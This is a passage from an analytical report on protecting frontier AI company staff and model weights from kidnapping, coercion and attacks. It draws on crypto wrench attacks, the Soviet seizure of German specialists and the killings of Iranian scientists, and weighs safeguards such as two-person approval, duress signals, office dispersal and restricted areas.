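An American experiment in the 1960s also weakens the idea that a few people hold the decisive knowledge. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public information, and they succeeded. The laboratory chose them because they didn't know the subject, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They never had to build the device, which would have taken much more practical skill, but the experiment suggests that capable outsiders can rediscover more than insiders expect.

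AI researchers probably depend less on tacit knowledge than bomb-makers did. Much of their work ends up as code, which runs the same for anyone who has it. They also change employers often, and California won't enforce most noncompete agreements. Their skill in choosing experiments, or in noticing early that a training run is going wrong, is harder to write down, but they take it with them when they change companies.

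Some methods spread even when no one changes jobs. OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025, along with a paper describing how it was trained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace and stay secret much longer.

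They also cite an estimate of how quickly methods improve. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance with a language model halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is an improvement of:

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times

By this measure, a secret that halves the cost of training is worth roughly eight months of ordinary progress. It could be worth more if its owner can combine it with later discoveries, or less if a competitor soon finds something similar. An average is also a poor guide to the value of the best secrets, which companies have the most reason to hide.

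AI may make individual researchers easier to replace, but so far it has automated little of the most inventive work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The scores are only a rough guide because they reflect the authors' judgement.

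Earlier evaluations had found that AI agents could make progress on narrow research tasks where success is easy to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test, in which researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and these systems improve quickly.

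There may well be a few people whose judgement a rival would badly want, but judgement would be the hardest thing for a captor to force out of someone or to check. If AI takes over more of the research, kidnappers may have less reason to target a brilliant scientist and more reason to target someone who can log in or approve a release, including administrators unknown outside the company.

### Kidnappings for cryptocurrency

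Criminals who attack cryptocurrency holders have more reason than most kidnappers to expect force to work. The victim can send the money immediately, the attacker can watch it arrive, and no bank can reverse the payment. A security specialist quoted in ASIS International's *Cryptocurrency Investors Up Security* said that robbing a random person in the street carries the same risk of arrest for perhaps a few hundred dollars.

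People in the industry call these crimes wrench attacks, after the joke that a cheap wrench can get a password that no computer could crack. CertiK's *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 in 2025, 75% more than in 2024. The firm counted 52 attacks in the first half of 2026, including 16 kidnappings and 20 home invasions, up from 39 attacks in the first half of 2025 (CertiK (2026)). All of the increase came in the first quarter, since the second quarter had 17 attacks in both years.

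Counts from sources other than CertiK, which sells security, also show a rise. A database kept by Jameson Lopp, who co-founded a company that stores bitcoin, shows roughly three times as many attacks in 2025 as in 2023, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). France's interior minister reported 77 crypto-related physical incidents there in the first half of 2026, while CertiK, which includes only cases it can verify from public sources, counted 33. So the true number of victims is probably much higher than the public counts.

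For a state, hacking is far more profitable than violence. Fortune's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (2025) reports that hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea took $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That is about 24 times the total from known violent crypto thefts in all of 2025, which came to about $58 million according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026). The comparison is less reassuring about local gangs, which may have plenty of members willing to use violence but nobody able to hack an exchange.

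AI researchers differ from cryptocurrency holders in what they can give an attacker. A login can stop working, and a training method needs testing and goes out of date, whereas stolen bitcoin can still be spent a year later. The comparison is closer for AI staff who own cryptocurrency or have become conspicuously rich. It also applies to families. CertiK found that attackers pressured holders by threatening their spouses, parents or children, and the handlers in the D'iu case allegedly collected details of employees' relatives too.

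COIN360, a cryptocurrency data site, reports that attackers got money in 67% of violent attempts to steal cryptocurrency in 2024, 49% in 2025 and 26% in 2026 up to late June. Chainalysis put the amount stolen in the first half of 2026 at $30 million, or $107 million counting failed demands and blocked or recovered payments (Infosecurity Magazine's *Violent Physical Crypto Thefts Surge to $30m in Losses* (2026)). In one Malaysian kidnapping, the family paid about $3 million, and the authorities froze and recovered most of it.

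Better controls may explain part of the fall in the success rate, but so may police work or a growing number of incompetent attackers. The number of attacks kept rising anyway. Making captives less useful may eventually discourage kidnappers, but it doesn't protect people attacked before criminals learn of the change.

### The Soviet removal of German specialists

The best-known large-scale attempt to seize skilled workers took place in the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. After the war, German engineers there had restarted V-2 missile production under Soviet supervision. In May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decision to move the missile work and its German experts to the Soviet Union by the end of the year, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. The Soviet secret police chief in Germany assigned some 2,500 security officers to the operation and gave the Germans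 no warning.

On the night of 21 to 22 October, armed soldiers knocked on the doors of more than 2,000 specialists in rockets, aircraft, nuclear science, chemistry and optics, and put them and their families on trains. Few of them had intended to leave Germany. The army supplied troops, railway wagons, fuel and food (RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*). Trains also carried the equipment of whole companies. Most of the Germans were well treated and stayed four to eight years, but many did not return until 1958, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*.

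German specialists whom the Soviet Union had brought in at gunpoint helped its engineers launch V-2 missiles in 1947 and taught them a good deal. But Soviet managers didn't trust foreigners they had coerced, and kept the rocket specialists away from the most secret designs. Sandboxx's *The Soviet version of Operation Paperclip was way bigger (but less successful)* argues that the United States gained more from a smaller number of Germans. The Americans offered many of their engineers a future they wanted, but they had also captured some of the best ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from using persuasion instead of force.

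No foreign state has comparable power over AI staff in San Francisco. The Soviet authorities controlled the streets, railways and factories, so they could move whole teams with their tools. They also wanted to copy a weapon that already existed. A modern kidnapper would struggle to hold even one researcher in secret, and would want help with a technology that may have changed considerably by the time the captive starts cooperating.

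The closest modern equivalent would probably be a government that stops researchers from leaving the country, as China did with the founders of Manus. It could then apply pressure slowly while letting them live at home and work with their usual colleagues. This is one reason for companies to worry more about some foreign trips than about an abduction outside the office.

### The killings of Iranian nuclear scientists

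Israel attacked Iranian scientists to deny Iran their knowledge. Six scientists linked to Iran's nuclear weapons work died in attacks before 2025, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020. Israel killed many more during the 12-day war of June 2025. Its ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died (Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran's nuclear know-how*). The Institute for Science and International Security's July 2025 study, *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, identified 19 dead. Eleven were on a list the Israeli military published. The other eight had much less clear links to nuclear weapons, and one of them, an AI expert, may have died only because a neighbouring building exploded. The attacks also killed many of the scientists' relatives.

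Zarka said the loss of the whole group had set the programme back by "quite a number of years". The institute argues more cautiously that, because leaks were so feared in the programme, full knowledge of how the parts fitted together probably existed "only in the heads of a few". Israel also destroyed archives and laboratories, and its warning to other scientists that they would die if they worked on weapons could have scared off replacements.

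Iranian officials replied that hundreds of scientists could replace those killed, but the president of a university that had lost five admitted that replacing them would take time. Many outside experts expected the killings to delay Iran's nuclear program but not end it. One said that blueprints existed and that "the next generation of PhD students will eventually figure it out" (UNB). RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025) concludes that killing scientists would not destroy the country's latent knowledge. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* adds that the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb.

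The backgrounds of the dead support both sides. The eleven on the Israeli list had an average age of 60 and included at least six senior managers, so Iran lost experience that takes decades to acquire. But ten of them had held university posts, and professors of that age have usually trained many students.

We may never know how much difference killing the scientists made, because the same campaign also destroyed buildings, equipment and documents. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again, and President Trump said that Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat (PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026)). That would mean the earlier attacks delayed the threat by less than a year, unless he exaggerated, in which case the new war is little evidence of what the scientists' deaths achieved.

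The institute's view of the earlier killings is more relevant to AI companies. It thinks the 2025 campaign did lasting damage, but it judged that the six earlier deaths disrupted the programme only in the short term and that Iran could manage the losses. So even people who believe in the strategy don't claim that isolated killings achieve much. Murdering one or two AI researchers would do terrible harm to them and their families but would probably slow the industry very little.

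AI companies are also less fragile than a secret weapons programme. Several work on similar methods, they recruit openly from universities around the world, and if one lost its best team, a rival would carry on. A small company built around a few founders looks more like the Iranian case, as does any project so secret that only three or four people understand all of it. Israel could act as it did because it was already at war, while a state that killed researchers in California would risk starting one.

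### Making any one person less useful

If a single employee can copy a model's weights, publish them or switch off the controls that protect them, anyone who controls that employee can do the same. Companies can guard against this by requiring two or more people to approve such actions. RAND's 2024 report includes this requirement from the third of its five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal staff. The computer system has to enforce the rule even in emergencies, because an attacker could coerce any administrator able to override it alone.

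The benefit depends on how separately an attacker has to deal with the two people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker who tries to coerce an employee has a 10% chance of getting their approval before the company notices. With one approver, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If two people must approve, and success with one makes success with the other no more likely, the chance is:

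10% × 10% = 1%

Now suppose that in a quarter of attacks the attacker can pressure both people together, and that they then either both give in or both hold out. The overall chance becomes:

(25% × 10%) + (75% × 1%) = 3.25%

| Share of attacks in which both people can be pressured together | Chance that the attacker gets both approvals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 25% | 3.25% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

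In the last row, the second approval adds nothing. A married couple would be a poor choice of approvers, as would two friends who commute in the same car. Sharing an office can cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

A kidnapper can also put pressure on two approvers at once when they are far apart. If the kidnapper sends the second approver a photograph of her colleague with a gun to his head, she may approve the request to save his life. A company should spare her that choice, for example by building in a delay of a day or two that neither approver can shorten, or by letting the security team freeze the request without asking either of them. CertiK recommends similar arrangements for cryptocurrency, with approvers in different places and a way to freeze transfers that doesn't depend on the person under threat.

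A careless second approver is a more ordinary problem. If she approves everything a trusted colleague sends her, the attacker only has to coerce the colleague, and the chance of success rises back to nearly 10%.

Approvers also fall ill and go on holiday. If each is available 95% of the time, two named people are both available only about 90% of the time. Letting any two out of three approve raises this to over 99%. An attacker who tried to coerce all three separately would need to succeed with only two, and would have a 2.8% chance of doing so. That is almost three times the risk with two named approvers, but still well below the 10% risk with one, and pressuring three people unnoticed is a much larger operation.

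Limiting what each person can see reduces an attacker's gain further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the data. At a company without internal barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At a better protected company, she gets a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe, so she couldn't reveal it even if someone threatened her.

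Some experts consulted for RAND's 2024 report insisted that model weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams, which strict barriers prevent. Limiting access to very few people also makes each of them a more attractive target. RAND included personal protection for executives and people who handle sensitive material only at its highest security level, which it said no company could yet reach. At least some protection would make sense much earlier, given RAND's warning about what minor criminals can do.

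### Signals that someone is acting under duress

A duress signal lets a victim ask for help while appearing to obey. It might be a phrase agreed in advance, or an alternative code that seems to work normally but silently alerts the security team. Some companies that store cryptocurrency for customers offer duress signals, according to Cointelegraph's *The Vast Majority of Crypto Wrench Attacks Happen in France* (2026). There seems to be no good public evidence on how often these signals help, since a victim who used one successfully has good reason to keep it secret.

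The response to a duress signal matters more than the signal itself. If the screen suddenly locks or a guard calls to ask what is wrong, the attacker may punish the victim. The system should appear to work normally while limiting what the victim can reach, and it should alert police without the attacker noticing. A standard delay on every request helps because the victim can truthfully say that it always takes this long.

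People forget codes when they are terrified, so the signal has to be simple, and staff need to practise it. It should also be optional. A company can tell employees that they may hand over whatever an attacker demands without being punished. The company loses little by this if it has already limited how much any one person can give away. The promise also makes victims more likely to call as soon as they are free, and the company can then cancel the access and assume that the secret is out.

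### Sharing what key people know

Shared knowledge helps most when an attacker wants to deprive the company of someone. If three people understand each part of a project, work can continue when one of them is missing. Colleagues can learn tacit skills by working alongside the expert that they couldn't fully learn from a written handover. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compulsory holidays and rotating duties for people with high privileges, mainly to expose misuse. Compulsory holidays also let a company find out whether it can manage for two weeks without an engineer it considers irreplaceable, while she can still answer the phone.

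Sharing an expert's knowledge with colleagues conflicts with limiting access, because every extra person who knows a secret could reveal it. A reasonable compromise is for several people to know each part and very few to know the whole. Passwords and approval rights don't need to be shared, since colleagues can learn how an expert thinks without being able to log in as her.

Companies should also be careful about how they describe their staff. A press release calling one scientist the genius behind a model may help with recruitment, but it could persuade a stranger that she is worth kidnapping. It would be safer to credit the team and say publicly that no employee can release a model alone, without naming the approvers.

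## Does gathering researchers in San Francisco offices raise or lower the danger?

AI companies mostly want their staff in the office, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. Working together there makes their staff easier to guard while they are indoors, but it also makes them easier to find, and one attack or accident could hurt many of them. Requiring two people to approve a model's release also protects less if both work on the same floor.

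### How concentrated are the researchers?

By August 2026, OpenAI was San Francisco's second-largest office tenant, behind Google, and Anthropic was fourth, according to Fortune (2026). Each had leased roughly a million square feet in two years. OpenAI has offices in Mission Bay, and Anthropic is expanding downtown, according to sf.citi, a local technology association. The property firm JLL counted 413 AI companies with offices in the city, up from 23 in 2022, according to CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market*.

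Headcounts for these buildings are harder to find. The Los Angeles Times (2025) put OpenAI's San Francisco staff at roughly 2,000 across five locations in June 2025, but the number is probably much higher now. There seems to be no equally clear public figure for Anthropic. At 200 square feet per person, a common planning figure, a million square feet would hold about 5,000 people, but companies that expect to grow often lease space before they can fill it.

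Many employees at frontier AI companies don't do research. SignalFire (2026), an investment firm that tracks hiring, found that staff in recruitment and personnel, finance, and legal roles made up about 17% of employees at six of these companies, and that figure excludes sales and marketing.

Estimates of the Bay Area's share of AI workers vary widely. *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026), from the property company CBRE, counts 98,699 people with AI skills there in June 2026, about 13% of the 751,000 in the United States and Canada. Its numbers come from LinkedIn, so a bank's data analyst can count as much as someone who designs training runs. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) also gives 13%, but for American job postings that mention AI. Fortune cites a job-tracking website that puts San Francisco's share of open AI jobs at over 40%.

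SignalFire's estimates of how concentrated AI engineers are depend heavily on its definitions. An earlier SignalFire report, described by GeekWire, placed 35% of American AI engineers in Silicon Valley and 10% in New York. By 2025, SignalFire placed more than 65% in San Francisco and New York combined, according to GlobeSt (2025). A fifth of the country's AI engineers are unlikely to have moved between the two reports, so SignalFire probably changed which engineers or what area it counted.

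No published figure covers only the people who build frontier models. The Bay Area's share of them is probably well above 13%, because the region has attracted 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020, according to CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). A 2021 Brookings study found that the region also produced a quarter of American AI conference papers, according to Axios' *A massive regional gap is opening around AI* (2021).

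AI research is less concentrated worldwide. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main research hubs. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A disaster in San Francisco could therefore cripple one or two companies, but AI research would continue elsewhere.

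### How clustering makes people easier to find

An attacker who can't find out where any researcher lives can still find the office, because newspapers report large leases and protesters have demonstrated outside several of the buildings. Employees who must be in the office every weekday also have fairly predictable commutes, and the building's guards can do little to protect them on the way.

Staff also take their work outside the office. They eat nearby, sometimes with a laptop open, and meet friends from rival companies at parties and talks where nobody checks badges. A spy could legally meet people from several companies in one evening. In a city with only one AI company, a stranger who kept turning up at such events would probably stand out more.

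Clustering also lets an attacker reach several targets in one trip. Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama went from Altman's home to OpenAI's headquarters in a single morning. The man accused of following Palantir employees allegedly started his surveillance near one of the company's offices.

A single event, such as an attack or an earthquake, could also affect many key people at once. The US Geological Survey estimated a 72% chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 in the Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. Most such earthquakes would not destroy a modern office, but one could close several companies' buildings at the same time and keep the police busy elsewhere.

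The industry's growth may also create local grievances. Fortune reports that average asking rents in the San Francisco area rose by more than $1,000 in a year, to $4,600 a month, and describes a housing market divided between people getting rich from AI and everyone else. None of the known incidents at AI companies seems to have been about rent, but a resentful neighbour can reach the office more easily than someone who has to travel to the city.

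### How clustering makes people easier to protect

A company with one large office can spend more on each entrance. Suppose a large site needs three guard posts staffed day and night, and four smaller sites need two each. At the invented rate of $60 an hour used earlier, one post costs $525,600 a year, so the costs are:

One site: 3 × $525,600 ≈ $1.6 million

Four sites: 8 × $525,600 ≈ $4.2 million

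A frontier AI company can afford the extra $2.6 million but may have more trouble finding experienced people for all eight posts. Guards and receptionists at a busy headquarters learn to recognise regular protesters and get practice handling odd visitors. Those at a quiet branch office may go years without a serious incident and respond badly to the first one.

Neighbouring companies can also warn each other. If guards turn a man away from one lobby, he may walk to the next, so his photograph is useful to both companies. Stop AI contacted several companies when Sam Kirchner disappeared, since nobody knew which one he might visit. But mistaken warnings spread too, and an innocent person could be unwelcome at a dozen buildings without knowing why. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing what someone said or did and who witnessed it, and by agreeing on a date to delete the record.

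Having the companies in one city helps police because officers learn the names of the buildings, the security managers and the people who cause concern. In April the officers who arrested Moreno-Gama recognised him from a photograph their department had circulated. If the firebombing and the second incident had happened in different states, police might have taken much longer to connect them. However, nobody seems to have published figures showing that police reach AI offices faster than other buildings, and guards still have to manage until police arrive.

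A known office also gives peaceful protesters somewhere to go. During OpenAI's lockdown, WIRED reported that groups had demonstrated outside OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices over the previous couple of years. PauseAI US said it plans its protests with the authorities and any security staff on site, and assigns a volunteer to keep the pavement clear. If companies hid their offices, some protests would probably move to executives' homes, where they are more frightening and guards know less about who is coming.

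Clustering probably makes an employee safer inside the building and somewhat less safe on the way there, though both risks are very small for most staff. The company also has to consider what happens if it loses the whole building.

### One office or four?

Suppose each office has a 1% chance per year (an invented number) of an event that leaves everyone who works there unable to continue working. A company with one office then has a 1% chance each year of losing everyone, so its expected loss is 1% of its staff a year.

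If it divides its staff equally among four offices with independent risks, the expected loss is the same:

4 × 1% × 25% = 1%

But the company is now almost four times as likely to lose at least one office:

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

It is far less likely to lose all four:

0.01⁴ = 1 in 100 million

Splitting a company's staff across four offices doesn't make an individual employee safer, because her own office still has a 1% chance of disaster. The company benefits if it can recover from losing a quarter of its staff but not from losing all of them, which depends on how it divides the work. If each office does something the others can't do without, a disaster at any one of them could stop the company, and dispersal raises the chance of a stoppage from 1% to 3.9%.

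The one-in-100-million figure is also much too low, because real offices share risks. Suppose one event, such as an earthquake or a coordinated attack, has a 0.2% chance of disabling all four offices at once, and each office's separate risk falls to about 0.8%, so its total risk remains 1%. The chance of losing all four is then about 0.2%, or one in 500. That is 200,000 times the chance with independent offices, but only a fifth of the chance with a single office.

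Attackers also choose where to go. A burst pipe or an electrical fire is more likely somewhere in four buildings than in one, but a man who hates a company doesn't turn into four men when it opens three more offices. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of one successful attack, however many offices the company has. The attacker picks the well-known headquarters, where 60% of the staff work, seven times out of 10. Otherwise he picks one of three small offices, each with about 13% of the staff. The expected loss is:

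1% × (70% × 60% + 30% × 13.3%) ≈ 0.46%

| Arrangement | Expected share of staff lost | Chance of losing at least one office | Chance of losing at least half the staff | Chance of losing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four equal offices, independent risks | 1% | 3.9% | 0.06% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four equal offices, some shared risk | 1% | 3.4% | 0.24% | 0.2% |
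| Headquarters and three small offices, one attacker | 0.46% | 1% | 0.7% | None in this example |

In this example, dispersal protects better against an attacker than against accidents because extra offices don't bring extra attacks, and each attack misses many of the staff. An attack on headquarters misses 40% of them, and an attack on a small office misses about 87%. If the small offices were so poorly guarded that attacks on them succeeded three times as often, the expected loss would rise only to 0.54%. But if all the key people work at headquarters, the chance of losing them is still 0.7%, not much lower than with one office, so a company that opens branches for its sales staff and keeps its researchers together gains little protection for its research.

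The example counts everyone in a disabled building as lost. But most people survive most emergencies, and many can work elsewhere within days, so a company could get some of the same benefit from a good evacuation plan and a spare office.

### Restricted areas inside the offices

AI companies have also begun to divide the space inside their buildings. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has turnstiles and walled-off "tented spaces", and keeps rooms for private and public meetings in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's superintelligence group works in a building in Menlo Park, south of San Francisco, that other employees can't enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

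The physical barriers are part of a wider attempt to limit what each employee knows. According to The Decoder's account of a Financial Times report, OpenAI introduced biometric access controls and "information tenting", under which staff can work only on projects they have clearance for. While the company was developing o1, its first reasoning model, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

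The tighter rules followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to develop its own through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Customers can collect those outputs over the internet, so walls and turnstiles don't prevent distillation, though they help to varying degrees with other problems.

| Threat | How much restricted areas help |
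|---|---|
| A stranger who tailgates into the lobby | A good deal, because he meets another locked barrier |
| A curious employee from another team | A good deal, if the computer systems enforce the same limits |
| A visitor who overhears a conversation | Some, if staff keep sensitive talk inside |
| A disloyal employee with clearance | Little, beyond limiting which projects she can see |
| Coercion of an employee with clearance | They limit what she can reveal but don't protect her |
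| An attack at home or on the pavement | None |

The charges against Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer, show the difference between forbidding entry to a room and physically preventing it. Prosecutors say cameras recorded him entering the executive conference room several times without authorisation (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*). The cameras helped investigators afterwards. A door that opened only for authorised badges might have kept him out, although someone could hold it open for a colleague they recognised. Alfozan has not been convicted, and the published account doesn't explain how he allegedly got in.

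Locked rooms are also of limited use if the same information is easy to find on a computer. According to AsiaOne, employees complained for years that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work separately under strict controls, and that its main code repository doesn't contain model weights.

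Barriers inside a company also slow research. An engineer who can't see another team's results may repeat a failed experiment and can't point out an obvious mistake. A researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026 wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. Managers who believe that will be tempted to grant clearances freely, and a restricted area offers much less protection if half the company can enter it.

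Office security doesn't protect employees at home, so companies also try to influence how they behave outside work. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms have introduced counterintelligence training that covers honeypots, in which a spy uses romance or sex to get close to someone. A short talk about this is sensible, because few engineers have experience with spies. But it could make people suspicious of a colleague's new partner, especially one from China or Russia, and staff will resent an employer that wants to know whom they are dating.

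### Spreading staff across several offices

The best reason to have several offices is that a company could continue after losing one. This works only if people in different cities can take over each other's most important tasks. Two teams that both know how to run a training system are a better safeguard than one team for training and another for sales.

A company could find people to staff offices outside San Francisco. CBRE counts almost 68,000 workers with AI skills in the New York area and about 42,000 around Seattle, and Brookings found that AI activity was starting to spread beyond its traditional centres. Some good researchers also refuse to move to San Francisco, so a second research centre might pay for itself even if nobody attacked the first.

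The case against spreading researchers across several offices is mostly about research and management attention. Researchers who sit together can interrupt each other with half-formed ideas instead of arranging a call across nine time zones. Copying sensitive work to another city gives thieves another place to steal it from. The smaller office may also get weaker security because the chief executive and the head of security rarely go there.

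Distance matters more than the number of buildings. Several offices in San Francisco share the same police force, protesters and earthquake risk, and during OpenAI's lockdown the police were concerned that the suspect might go to other company sites. Another office a mile away would help after a fire, but one in Seattle or London would also help after a San Francisco earthquake.

### Remote work

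Remote work leaves an attacker no single building to target. He would have to find each researcher separately, and he wouldn't know many of their names. Remote work also suits people with small children or sick parents, and it lets someone who has been threatened stay with relatives in another city without taking leave.

A home has no receptionist and usually no guard, so a researcher may be safer in the office if an attacker already has her address. Remote work also makes coercion harder to notice. Colleagues soon ask questions when someone misses an in-person meeting, but a kidnapper could make a remote worker send a message saying she has a cold. The company would also have to either let remote researchers use sensitive systems from places it can't inspect or keep them off the most secret work.

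The strongest objection to dispersing researchers is probably that it would harm their research. Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu (2023) found in *Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas*, a study of about 20 million scientific papers and four million patents, that scattered teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. The two kinds of team may have differed in other ways, and most of the papers predate modern video calls, so the result may not fully apply to a software company whose members share code all day.

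AI companies already mostly require full-time office attendance, according to CBRE's *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026). It also reports that only 7% of Bay Area technology job postings offered remote work in April 2026, down from 24% in mid-2022. CBRE leases and manages offices, so it has a financial interest in this trend, but the job postings are still evidence of what employers want.

Companies can still tell staff to work from home for a day or two when a threat names the office and nobody knows where the suspect is. This causes little disruption, but it would be a poor response to a threat that names an employee's street.

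### Limits on leaders travelling together

Some companies forbid their most senior people to share a plane. In June 2010 a chartered plane crash in the Republic of the Congo killed the entire board of Sundance Resources, an Australian mining company. If an AI company's chief executive, chief scientist and head of security died together, the company would lose the people best able to handle the emergency.

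The same arithmetic applies to flights as to offices. Taking separate flights makes losing both leaders much less likely, though it doesn't make either one safer. This costs little on scheduled flights. With private aircraft, it can mean paying for a second plane, and the leaders lose several hours of uninterrupted conversation.

The rule does less against violence, because the travellers usually meet again at the same hotel or on the same stage. A company worried about an attack or detention abroad would do better to leave someone at home with the knowledge and authority to run it. The American government similarly keeps one cabinet member away from the building when the president addresses Congress. The rule should also cover staff retreats, which may put many more of a company's key people in one place than any flight does.

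### An isolated campus

The most drastic alternative is to move the most sensitive research to a fenced site far from any city, as the American government did with its atomic bomb research. At Los Alamos, in the mountains of New Mexico, soldiers controlled the gates and families lived inside. Strangers are easy to notice at such a site, and there are no public cafés or commuter trains where they can watch staff. Guards can also protect relatives, whom an attacker could otherwise threaten.

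Researchers can also share their work more openly inside a fenced site. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the whole problem. An AI company that trusted everyone on its campus might need fewer tented rooms than a company in the middle of San Francisco.

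The isolation of Los Alamos did not stop Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists who worked there, from spying for the Soviet Union. Their security passes let them through the gate every day. Isolating AI researchers would be no better at stopping one who had decided to help another government.

A campus also puts the company back in the situation described in the first row of the table, with everyone at one site. Fences protect well against a lone attacker with a grievance, but a state willing to use missiles would have its targets in one place. A second campus would reduce that risk, at great expense.

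Recruiting people to an isolated site like Los Alamos might be even harder than building it. Los Alamos residents accepted military censors reading their letters and limits on their travel because their country was at war. An AI researcher today could resign and join a competitor with an office in a city. Researchers' partners would have to give up their jobs or live apart from them, and a site that required American security clearances would exclude many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on.

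Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what the company was doing. Journalists and independent scientists would meet fewer of its staff, and an employee worried about an unsafe model might hesitate to contact anyone outside if her employer controlled her housing as well as her job. Strong whistleblower protections and regular outside inspections could reduce this problem, but each inspector would be another person with access to the company's secrets.

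A campus makes the most sense for a small project that a hostile state badly wants to steal or destroy. The known incidents at AI companies mostly involved individuals, and they happened at homes and ordinary offices or began online. Moving thousands of people to the desert would be a disproportionate response to those incidents, particularly since executives would still have to leave the site to meet customers, investors and governments.
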